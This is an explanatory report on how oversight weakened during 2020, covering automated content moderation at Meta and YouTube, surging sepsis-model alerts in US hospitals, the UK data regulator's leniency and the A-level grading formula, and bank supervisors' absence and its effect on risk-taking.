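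In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what employees told the Guardian, including their descriptions of "skeleton teams" and software that missed nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be right, since a better average can hide worse results in some languages. According to the European Commission, users across all platforms in the EU have won 30% of 165 million appeals since they gained a legal right to challenge decisions, but that rate has the same flaw as YouTube's. The EU now also requires platforms to publish the error rates of their automated moderation, which neither company's 2020 figures included.

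The evidence linking this change to 2020 is weak. Technology companies had wanted computers to do more moderation for years before the pandemic sped up the change, as Michigan Public (2020) reported that March. But YouTube then brought reviewers back. In its 2026 announcement, Meta justified the change by better accuracy and didn't mention the pandemic, while people familiar with the plan told the Financial Times that the main aim was to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. The companies may have learned from 2020 how much they could automate, but this doesn't show that they would have kept more reviewers without that experience.

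Meta's language models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If Meta keeps cutting reviewers, it will have fewer new decisions to correct the models with. YouTube had the same problem in 2020 when reviewers were sent home, but Meta's shortage would result from a business decision.

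## Hospital sepsis alerts in the first months of COVID-19

In March 2020, the FDA and the online platforms sent many of their overseers home. Hospital nurses and doctors stayed at work, with full access to their patients and records. But their patients had changed, and software that warns of sepsis began sending many more alerts. After nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained, a committee switched the alerts off within a month of the first COVID-19 admission.

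### How a sepsis model works

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Its early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing, also occur in many other illnesses. A sepsis model calculates a score from the vital signs and laboratory values in a patient's electronic record and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

Raising a sepsis model's alert threshold reduces the number of false alerts staff receive, but the model then misses more cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested one such model on 31,951 hospital stays, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases, or about 650. It raised alerts for only 12% of the stays without sepsis, but because most stays were in this group, that produced about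 3,800 false alerts, or about six for every correct one.

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, makes a model that predicts sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It performed poorly even before the pandemic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

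A model like this can start sending more alerts even if no one has changed it. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call it dataset shift and use the term only when the mismatch makes the model perform worse. An emergency can change P(x), how common each set of patient signs x is, or P(y | x), how likely a patient with those signs is to have bacterial sepsis (y).

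Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fever and fast breathing, 30 of whom have bacterial sepsis, and its sepsis model alerts staff to all 100. Then 100 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same signs, but only five of them have bacterial sepsis. The model now raises 200 alerts, of which 35 are correct, so the share of correct alerts falls from 30% to 17.5%. The model's formula and threshold haven't changed, but a given score now indicates a lower chance of bacterial sepsis. This is an example of distribution shift, which also affected banks' credit and market models in 2020.

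### Alerts in 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured the increase in alerts. They collected the Epic model's scores from hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. At every hospital, they counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The figures are daily numbers for all 24 hospitals combined.

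| Week | Patients | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the week in the table's first row and the week three weeks after the first case, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose in the larger hospitals and varied more among the smaller ones.

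Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to set off an alert. That alone would raise the share of patients with alerts, but it can't explain the rise in the number of alerts. Two weeks after the first case, the number of patients had fallen by 32% and alerts had risen by only 9%. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by another 5%, but alerts rose by 44%. Most of this increase must have come from sicker patients, many of them presumably with COVID-19. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%.

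Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not check them against diagnoses or follow what happened to the patients, so their study can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong or harmed anyone. Some were probably right, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis caused by the virus in 28% of COVID-positive patients' stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. By that measure, a COVID-19 patient picked at random was more likely to have sepsis than a patient the Epic model had flagged in normal times, although the two studies covered different hospitals and years.

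Even a correct alert could be unhelpful. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and that this response may not suit a patient with a virus. Alerts also take time to answer, and Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who worked on the study, said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

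### How Michigan switched the alerts off

Nurses at Michigan reported that the model was alerting too often. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission, its clinical AI governing committee switched the alerts off. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no error rates, and one of them chaired the committee. The later count by Wong and colleagues supports the nurses' complaint about volume, since the pause coincided with the rise in alerts, but doesn't show whether the model had become less accurate.

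Turning the alerts off may have put patients at risk. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. A model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases probably offered less protection than that. The studies also covered various alert systems in normal conditions, and Wong and colleagues judge that such systems have not reliably improved patients' outcomes. Nurses and doctors could still look for sepsis themselves, whereas YouTube would have left many more harmful videos up without its classifiers. The committee's decision therefore looks reasonable, even though nobody could be sure at the time that the alerts were wrong.

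The hospital could act quickly because one group was responsible for its AI tools and had the authority to stop them. Nurses were in effect monitoring the alert volume, and their complaints reached that group. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on monitoring clinical AI, likewise found that monitoring was more likely to lead to action when it came with a way to correct the problem and people able to interpret the results. Finlayson and colleagues add that staff who report a concern should hear back, so they know someone has noted it.

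Outsiders were unlikely to step in. Epic's tool did not have to go through FDA review, and no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. No regulator was collecting reports that might have revealed the problem if Michigan's nurses had said nothing, and no one had a duty to warn other hospitals once Michigan had found it.

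Relying on nurses to spot problems with a model has limits, because they see alerts one patient at a time. They can tell when there are too many alerts, but they can't easily tell what share are wrong or how many cases the model misses. This may be why the Epic model's poor accuracy in normal times went unrecognised for so long, while a sudden rise in alerts drew complaints within weeks.

Slow changes are harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed about one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Distribution shift can also make a model miss a crisis altogether, in which case there are no extra alerts to prompt complaints. Finlayson and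 colleagues cite Google Flu Trends, a tool for estimating flu levels, which failed to detect the 2009 swine flu epidemic.

### How many hospitals check their models

The Epic model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan. Each hospital therefore needs to check the model against its own patients' records rather than rely on another hospital's test.

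More hospitals now check predictive models on their own data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey of hospitals. Among those with predictive AI in their electronic records, 71% had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models on local data by 2024, up from 63% a year earlier, and 58% monitored most or all of them after putting them into use. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also counted hospitals whose models run outside the electronic record, and its figures were lower, at 66% for accuracy checks and 53% for monitoring. About a third of hospitals did not check most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them in use.

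Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024 show large differences between kinds of hospital. Each percentage is the share of hospitals that did a given check for most or all of their models.

| Kind of hospital | Accuracy check | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Uses the leading records supplier | 80% | 63% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 49% |
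| Urban | 75% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 51% |
| For-profit | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 48% |

Money and expertise probably explain much of this. An analysis of the previous year's survey found that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models did more local testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

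Independent hospitals are the least likely to monitor their models, but they are much less likely to have any. In 2024, 37% of them used predictive AI in their records, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. Systems own more than two-thirds of hospitals, so these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the hospitals that leave many of their models unmonitored belong to a system. Help aimed only at small independent hospitals would not reach most of these hospitals.

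The surveys probably make checking look more common than it is. Only about half the hospitals responded, they reported on themselves, and 18% did not know whether they monitored their models. The accuracy question was whether a hospital had evaluated its models, so a single test years earlier could count. A test from 2019 would have shown little about how a sepsis model was performing in April 2020.

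Hospitals have also kept adding AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025. They also found that 77% used generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes, up from 32% in 2024. The study doesn't cover how many hospitals check their models, so the 2024 figures on this remain the best national guide.

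AI governance is spreading but is often still basic. In a 2025 survey of 233 health systems, nearly 70% of finance chiefs said they had some AI governance structure, up from 40% in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that only 18% described theirs as mature, and most of those were large. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began certifying responsible use of AI, including monitoring, but certification is voluntary (HIT Consultant, 2026).

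### What this means for the next emergency

Many hospitals would have a harder time than Michigan did. Where nobody monitors a model, staff can notice a surge in alerts but may have no one to tell. Having more overseers doesn't necessarily help. Three-quarters of hospitals told Chang and colleagues that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. But the question was about evaluation, so a hospital could name four groups even if none had clear authority to switch a model off at short notice.

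An emergency also makes accuracy checks harder, because the clinicians who could establish which patients really had sepsis are busy treating them. Counting alerts is much easier, since software can divide the day's alerts by the number of patients without knowing who was ill. Across the 24 hospitals, that share stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. A warning set at 12% would have gone off in the third week after that case, probably about a week before Michigan's committee acted, and given the committee a reason to check the model before the wards filled with alerts. The warning would not have proved that the model was failing, because most of the rise at that point came from a drop in the number of healthier patients.

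This method works less well for generative AI. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals now use software that drafts notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. If a new disease made those notes less accurate, the number of notes might not change, so someone would have to read them to find the mistakes.

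## Britain's data regulator and the algorithms of 2020

No regulator was responsible for noticing when sepsis alerts surged in American hospitals. In Britain, the data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did regulate most software that makes decisions about people. In April 2020 it announced that it would be more lenient with the organisations it regulates. Over the next four months, the government launched a contact-tracing programme without a legally required privacy assessment, and the exam regulator graded school-leavers with a formula that the government dropped four days after results day. There is little evidence that the ICO's leniency caused either failure.

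### What the ICO stopped doing

The ICO can demand written answers from an organisation, audit it without its consent, order it to change its practices, and fine it. In 2020 the maximum fine was €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

The pandemic policy affected most of these powers. According to SCL's *ICO statement on their regulatory approach during coronavirus pandemic* (2020), the ICO paused its audit work, planned to use its formal powers less and allow longer deadlines when it did, and expected to set lower fines because companies had less money. It also suspended formal action against public bodies with backlogs of information requests. It still wanted organisations to report data breaches within 72 hours, though it accepted that some would be late. It promised to be tough on anyone who exploited the crisis. Carey reported in *Data watchdog relaxes regulatory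 function to prioritise guidance on complying with law* that the ICO also expected to open fewer investigations and to remain flexible for "many months to come".

The FDA had stopped inspections mainly to protect its own staff, whereas the ICO mostly cited the strain on the organisations it regulates. The ICO's was therefore chiefly a case of relaxed rules, although travel limits would have ruled out on-site audits anyway. By July the ICO was ready to do some audits remotely, according to a draft policy in its *Approach to updating the Regulatory Action Policy (‘RAP’) and Statutory Guidance* (2020).

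The same board paper describes a less visible delay. In March the ICO's lawyers had warned that its guidance did not explain how the ICO calculated fines, so companies could challenge them as arbitrary. The lawyers called this the most urgent problem with the guidance. The board agreed to fix it but postponed the public consultation because of the pandemic, and staff did not ask to restart it until July.

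The policy was most lenient towards organisations fighting the pandemic. Under the July draft, the ICO could settle a complaint without contacting an organisation that was busy on the front line. This was considerate, but some of those organisations were also starting large new uses of health data.

### Had the ICO shut down?

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, thought the ICO had given up far too much. Its *Response to the call for evidence* (2020), sent to a parliamentary committee, argues that stopping audits also weakened the ICO's written demands, because a company that expects no visit can send false or incomplete answers. A tribunal that hears information cases had also paused its work, leaving people fewer ways to challenge misuse of their data.

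The group compared the ICO with 14 other British public bodies and found that 11 had kept up their oversight. Only two, the care inspectorate and the tax authority, had cut back, and both had arranged substitutes for visits. The group also found that all 12 European data regulators it looked at were still enforcing the law. This European comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the only evidence for Hungary is a fine dated 4 March and the only evidence for Spain is one dated 19 March. Both fines must have come from investigations that began before the lockdowns.

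The ICO replied that it had paused only 10% of its cases and investigations, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO strikes back at claims it has shut down all cases*. It said it still looked at every complaint and breach report but was concentrating on those likely to do the most harm. This rebuts the charge of a full halt, but it doesn't show how actively the ICO was pursuing the 90% of cases that stayed open. The figure also counts a complaint about one late letter the same as an inquiry into an entire industry.

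### The inquiry into advertising auctions

One of the paused cases did concern an entire industry. In real-time bidding, software auctions the advertising space on a web page while the page loads, and it may send details about the visitor to hundreds of companies to attract bids. McDougall (2019), then an executive director at the ICO, wrote in *ICO Adtech update report published following industry engagement* that the ICO had chosen the subject because it was complex and risky and because the industry understood data protection poorly.

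On 7 May 2020 the ICO paused its adtech inquiry, saying it did not want to put "undue pressure on any industry", according to the News Media Association's *ICO Pauses Adtech Investigation*. The inquiry resumed on 22 January 2021. In the ICO's *Adtech investigation resumes* (2021), McDougall said the pause had let the office prioritise pandemic work. He also said the auctions were using people's sensitive data without the explicit consent this required. The ICO planned compulsory audits of specific companies and promised to publish its final findings, but it is unclear how the inquiry ended.

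The pause lasted eight and a half months, during which a practice that the ICO itself considered unlawful continued. The pause does not explain why the inquiry was slow. Johnny Ryan, who worked for the privacy-focused browser maker Brave, had reported the practice to the ICO. He complained that the office had not used any of its statutory powers in 30 months, according to ITPro's *ICO restarts AdTech probe following threats of legal action*. More than 21 of those months fell outside the pause. The Open Rights Group had threatened to sue over the lack of action even before the pandemic, as ITPro's *ICO faces legal action over ‘failure to regulate’ adtech industry* reported.

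Complaints about the ICO continued after the pandemic. In November 2025 more than 70 organisations and experts asked Parliament to investigate a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO, according to Statewatch's *Inquiry needed over lack of enforcement against "egregious and repeated data breaches"* (2025). Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) reports two fines in a year with nearly 40,000 complaints. Both accounts come from the ICO's opponents, Good Law Project is in a legal dispute with it, and fines are only one way of enforcing the law. Still, the ICO seems to have been a cautious enforcer before 2020 and to have become more cautious that year.

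### Test and Trace starts without its assessment

England's Test and Trace programme began on 28 May 2020. Its staff asked people with COVID-19 whom they had met, then contacted those people. The programme held sensitive data on a very large number of people, and the law required the health department to complete a data protection impact assessment before the programme began. In such an assessment, an organisation describes what it will do with the data, judges whether all of it is necessary, and sets out how to reduce the risks. Unlike some laws, this one did not let an organisation do the assessment afterwards in an emergency.

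The department had not completed the assessment. The Open Rights Group threatened to take the government to court, and in a letter of 15 July, seven weeks after the launch, the department conceded that the assessment was legally required and still being finalised. It had also been unable to justify keeping the data for 20 years and agreed to keep it for eight instead, according to Open Rights Group's *Government admits Test and Trace unlawful*. This change suggests that the assessment would have made a practical difference, since deciding how long to keep data is part of it. The department said there was "no evidence" of unlawful use of the data, The New European reported.

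The Open Rights Group said that the ICO should have acted, and in August a cross-party group of MPs made the same complaint, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2020). The ICO's suspension of audits is a poor explanation for why it didn't, because it could still have sent a letter asking whether the document existed, which is how a campaign group with far weaker powers found out. The gentler policy towards front-line bodies may have made the ICO reluctant to press the department, but nobody has shown that it would have pressed harder in a normal year. In any case, the legal duty was the department's, and it failed to meet it.

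### How the A-level formula worked

A-levels are the exams that most English applicants to university take at 18. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams, and ministers told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to arrange grades that followed a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have got and a ranking of the students in each subject.

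Ofqual had good reason not to use teachers' grades unadjusted. Doing so would have raised the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7% and put students with strict teachers at a disadvantage. Ofqual therefore used a formula, which its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out in nine steps. An invented class of ten students illustrates the main steps.

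1. Look up the school's past results in the subject. Over three years, 30 students took it: three got an A, nine a B, 12 a C and six a D. So 10% got an A, 40% at least a B, 80% at least a C, and everyone at least a D.
2. Compare this year's students with the earlier ones, using the exams they took at 16 (GCSEs). Suppose that, nationally, 45% of students with GCSEs like the earlier group's get at least a B, and 55% of students with GCSEs like this year's group's do. This class is stronger by ten percentage points.
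3. Add the difference to the school's past result, so the share with at least a B rises from 40% to 50%. Assume there is no change at the other grades. The class now gets one A, four Bs, three Cs and two Ds.
4. Hand out those grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.
5. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally so that each subject's results match a national prediction. This could move a student who was close to a boundary.

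Steps 1 to 3 amount to one equation for each grade:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of past students at the school who got that grade or better, p is the share that the national pattern predicts for them, and q is the share it predicts for this year's class. The weight r is the proportion of students with GCSE records, either this year or in past years, whichever is lower. If every student has a record, r is 1 and P is 40% + (55% − 45%) = 50%. If only 80% do, r is 0.8 and P is 48%.

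| Rank in class | Teacher's grade | Formula's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 and 3 | A | B |
| 4 and 5 | B | B |
| 6 | B | C |
| 7 and 8 | C | C |
| 9 | C | D |
| 10 | D | D |

Four of the ten students got a lower grade than their teacher had given them. The teacher's grades had no effect on the result, because the formula used only the ranking. The top student could not realistically get an A*, however brilliant, because nobody at the school had got one in the previous three years. Two students had to get a D, even if all ten had done work good enough for a C.

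Very small classes were exempt from this, because past results are a poor guide to how three or four people will do. Ofqual measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the number in past years, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. If the result was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended them with the formula, and from 15 upwards it used the formula alone. The invented class, with ten students and 30 predecessors, has a harmonic mean of 15, so the formula alone would decide its grades. A class with five students and 15 predecessors would have a harmonic mean of 7.5, and its teacher's grades would count for 75% of the result.

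### The results and the retreat

Ofqual published the results on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' 718,276 A-level grades, or about 281,000. It lowered 35.6% by one grade and 3.5% by two or more, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. The share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, slightly higher than in 2019.

Small classes did best because many of them kept their teachers' optimistic grades. The formula alone determined the results at 71% of the schools and colleges with maths entrants, but at only 2% of those with German entrants. The share of grades at A or above rose by 0.8 percentage points in maths and 13.3 in German.

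The effect also varied by type of school. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent (fee-paying) schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Between 2018 and 2019, the changes for these three groups had all been between −1.1 and −1.9 points, although Ofqual described differences like those in 2020 as typical of any year. In proportion, independent schools and comprehensives gained similar amounts, each with about a tenth more top grades than the year before, while the colleges gained almost nothing.

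On 17 August the government abandoned the formula. Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the formula's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar methods and also went back to the schools' grades.

### Which checks happened

Ofqual did more checking than the outcome might suggest. Unlike the health department, it had completed a data protection impact assessment, according to Ofqual (2020). It compared several formulas on data from earlier years and looked for bias against particular groups of students. When tested on 2019 results, excluding very small entries, the chosen formula put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects.

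That test was lenient. Its standard was "within one grade", but one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. It also treated the ranking of students as correct, and nobody could know whether the rankings that teachers made in 2020 were correct.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, reviewed all four nations' methods in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). It found that the exam regulators had done a good job of checking the data that schools sent in and the overall pattern of results, but it identified three main gaps. Few people looked at individual students' results before publication, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with mistakes. Too few outside statisticians had tested the methods. The regulators also did not publish full details until results day.

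The lack of individual review also mattered legally, because data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. Ofqual told the ICO that no such decisions took place, since teachers and exam board staff were involved. Information Rights and Wrongs' *A-levels and data protection* (2020) pointed out that this seemed to conflict with Ofqual's privacy statement. Supplying the ranking, as teachers did, is not the same as reviewing the formula's results. According to Decision Marketing's *ICO whacked for ‘pathetic’ response to A-level outrage*, the ICO repeated Ofqual's position in public and added that the law requires fairness even when a decision is not automated.

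### Would more time or a stronger regulator have helped?

More time would have helped with the worst cases. Software could have listed the roughly 25,000 results that the formula had lowered by two or more grades. At 15 minutes each, checking them would have taken about 6,300 hours. The exam boards sent Ofqual nearly complete results only about a week before publication, and finishing the checks in that week would have taken about 180 people working full time. The boards could have used some of the many examiners they hire every summer, who had no exams to mark in 2020.

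Such a review would not have affected the roughly 256,000 results that the formula had lowered by one grade. Ministers wanted national results close to those of earlier years, and teachers' grades were far higher, so many students were going to get less than their teachers thought they deserved. All four nations' methods failed, which also suggests that the problem was hard to avoid, although the methods shared a basic approach and a deadline. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that it was always going to be very hard for any formula to win public confidence.

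Greater openness might have achieved more, and it would have taken little extra time. Ofqual kept the details back partly because teachers might have changed their grades if they had known the method. That reason no longer applied once schools had submitted the grades in early June. If the formula was nearly final by then, Ofqual could have given outside statisticians two months to find the advantage for small classes and the cap on strong students at weak schools.

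It is harder to see what a fully active ICO would have changed. It knew about the case and was already talking to Ofqual before results day. Its audits examine how an organisation handles personal data, and would not necessarily have tested whether a formula predicts grades well. No other regulator was ready to test this either. On 12 August the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) said that regulating the government's operational use of such models was outside its role, and it carried out its review only after the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for one. Ofqual, which would normally supervise the people setting grades, had designed the formula itself. Extra staff at the ICO would not have filled this gap unless someone had also given the ICO the job of testing the formula.

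GRC World Forums reported that the ICO continued to monitor Ofqual after the formula was dropped. In August 2021 the ICO, which is also the freedom of information regulator, ordered Ofqual to release statistics on how the formula had changed grades, and the decision then went to appeal, according to the ICO's *Ofqual* (2021). By the time of the order, the government had cancelled exams for a second summer, and the education secretary had promised that this time it would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

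## Bank supervisors in financial panics and after a hack

It is hard to tell whether British organisations handled personal data worse while the ICO was lenient with them. Economists can answer such questions better for banks, because banks regularly report their loans and capital, and some supervisors record how they spend their hours. The best evidence comes from American savings institutions whose supervisors nearly all quit in 1983. In later crises supervisors stayed, but they had too many troubled banks to watch, or they cut back examinations to relieve the banks. In 2025 several large banks stopped sending files to one supervisor because hackers had been reading its e-mail.

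### What bank examiners check

Governments supervise banks partly because others, such as the deposit insurer, bear some of the losses when a bank fails. Regulation sets fixed rules, such as how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) a bank must have, while supervision relies more on judgement. According to VoxEU, an economics website, supervisors can consider whether a bank manages its risks well and whether its executives leave the risk managers out of important decisions. They rate each bank from 1 (safest) to 5 and can press it to fix the problems they find. In the US, the Federal Reserve shares this work with other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised 1,010 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

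Banks use statistical models, some based on machine learning, to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a trading portfolio could lose. Examiners can't rebuild each model, so they mostly look at how well the bank tests its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, describes the main tests. The bank's staff review the model's design and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. They should be independent enough to criticise the model and senior enough to get it changed.

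The guidance replaced a version from 2011 and is not enforceable. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of a model leads to illegal or unsafe practices. A bank should normally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent business need can use the model before validating it if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. This exception is sensible, but in a panic the bank may have no one free to do the extra monitoring.

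### What savings institutions did when their supervisors quit

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank for five southern states moved its headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The bank supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided nearly 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

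A separate staff of examiners checked the thrifts' books for breaches of the rules, but had no authority to question what a loan was worth, which was the supervisors' job. Fewer examiners than supervisors left, but the move disrupted the examiners' work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of those still carried out took part of a day instead of several days.

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) treated the move as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. Supervisors usually pay most attention to banks already in trouble, which makes it hard to separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the trouble. Here the staff loss had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition. Texas politicians had wanted the office since the 1950s, Arkansas had lost the influence in Congress that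 had kept it in Little Rock, and the official reason for the move was better transport links.

The study compared federally chartered thrifts in the five states with those elsewhere, which followed the same federal rules. It used the difference-in-differences method, like the study of pollution after the EPA relaxed enforcement. The main measure was the share of a thrift's assets in riskier property investments, such as construction loans and loans on commercial buildings. In the year before the move, this share moved in parallel in the two groups. Afterwards it rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the thrifts that had lost their supervisors, and by the end of 1985 the difference was more than seven points. Thrifts' capital averaged about 3.5% of assets at the time, so losing half of those extra investments would have wiped out a typical thrift's capital.

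The affected thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than the others. They reported slightly more capital relative to assets, but only because they counted more items of doubtful value, such as goodwill and losses they had not yet recognised. Without these items, their capital ratio fell by about one percentage point relative to the other thrifts. A supervisor who looked only at reported capital would have concluded that they had become slightly safer. The FDA had a similar problem when it relied on documents that drug factories chose to send.

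In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Many thrifts had their first thorough examination in two or three years, and the share of their assets in riskier categories stopped rising relative to that of other thrifts. The visiting staff did not know the local institutions, so supervisors can apparently do much of this work without that knowledge.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the increased risk-taking is an oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana. To test this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, with those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor, and again found more risk-taking in Arkansas. The increase was no larger in Texas than in the rest of the district. They also examined commercial banks of similar size and business in the same five states. These banks faced the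 same local economy but had other supervisors, and they did not take more risk than similar banks elsewhere.

The estimate of the damage is less certain. Kandrac and Schlusche calculate that the extra risk raised a thrift's chance of failing by about five percentage points, and from this they estimate roughly 24 more failures and $5.4 billion in losses for the deposit insurer. But five per cent of the about 170 federally chartered thrifts is only eight or nine. The figure of 24 makes sense only if it covers all of the district's nearly 500 thrifts, most of which had state charters and were not in the main comparison. The evidence that supervisors closed failing thrifts too slowly is stronger. A year before they failed, thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as failing thrifts elsewhere to have less capital than the rules required.

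The study covers only one district, so another event affecting only its thrifts in late 1983 could have distorted the result. Thrifts were also unusually likely to misuse the freedom, because Congress had just let them make riskier loans and their owners had so little capital left that they had little to lose. A well-capitalised bank that misses one examination has less reason to gamble. The thrifts also went without normal supervision for about two years, far longer than most emergencies last. Still, this is better evidence than the pollution study that less oversight changes the behaviour of those being overseen. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same main conclusions. The return of supervisors could stop thrifts from making more risky loans, but it could not undo the loans they had already made.

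### Who gets less attention when other banks are in trouble

In most panics supervisors stay at work, and the troubled banks take up their time. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) studied this in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, using Federal Reserve records of hours worked from 1998 to 2014 that covered about 770 companies that own banks. Each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks has its own supervisors, who do nearly all the work on the companies in its district. If one company gets into trouble, the extra hours have to come from the same office.

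They come from the small banks. In an earlier version of the research, which the New York Fed presented in a set of slides, the hours spent on a bank company with under $10 billion in assets changed with trouble elsewhere in the district roughly as follows:

Hours = usual hours × e^(−0.31 × D)

Supervisors usually spend about 300 hours a year on a small company. If the share of the other companies' assets that belongs to companies rated 3 or worse rises from zero to one half, supervisors spend about 14% less time on the small company. That is a loss of about 43 hours, or roughly one person's working week. Large companies do not lose a statistically detectable number of hours.

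That may be a sensible way to use scarce time, since a large bank's failure does more damage. But the effect of the lost week is hard to measure. Supervisors spend the most time on the banks most likely to fail, just as doctors see sick people more often than healthy ones, so a simple comparison would make it look as if supervision hardly helps. Eisenbach and colleagues looked for differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. Some banks got fewer hours because their neighbours were in trouble. Others got more because they ranked among the largest in their district, though equally large banks elsewhere did not. Smaller, healthy banks needed an examination only every other year.

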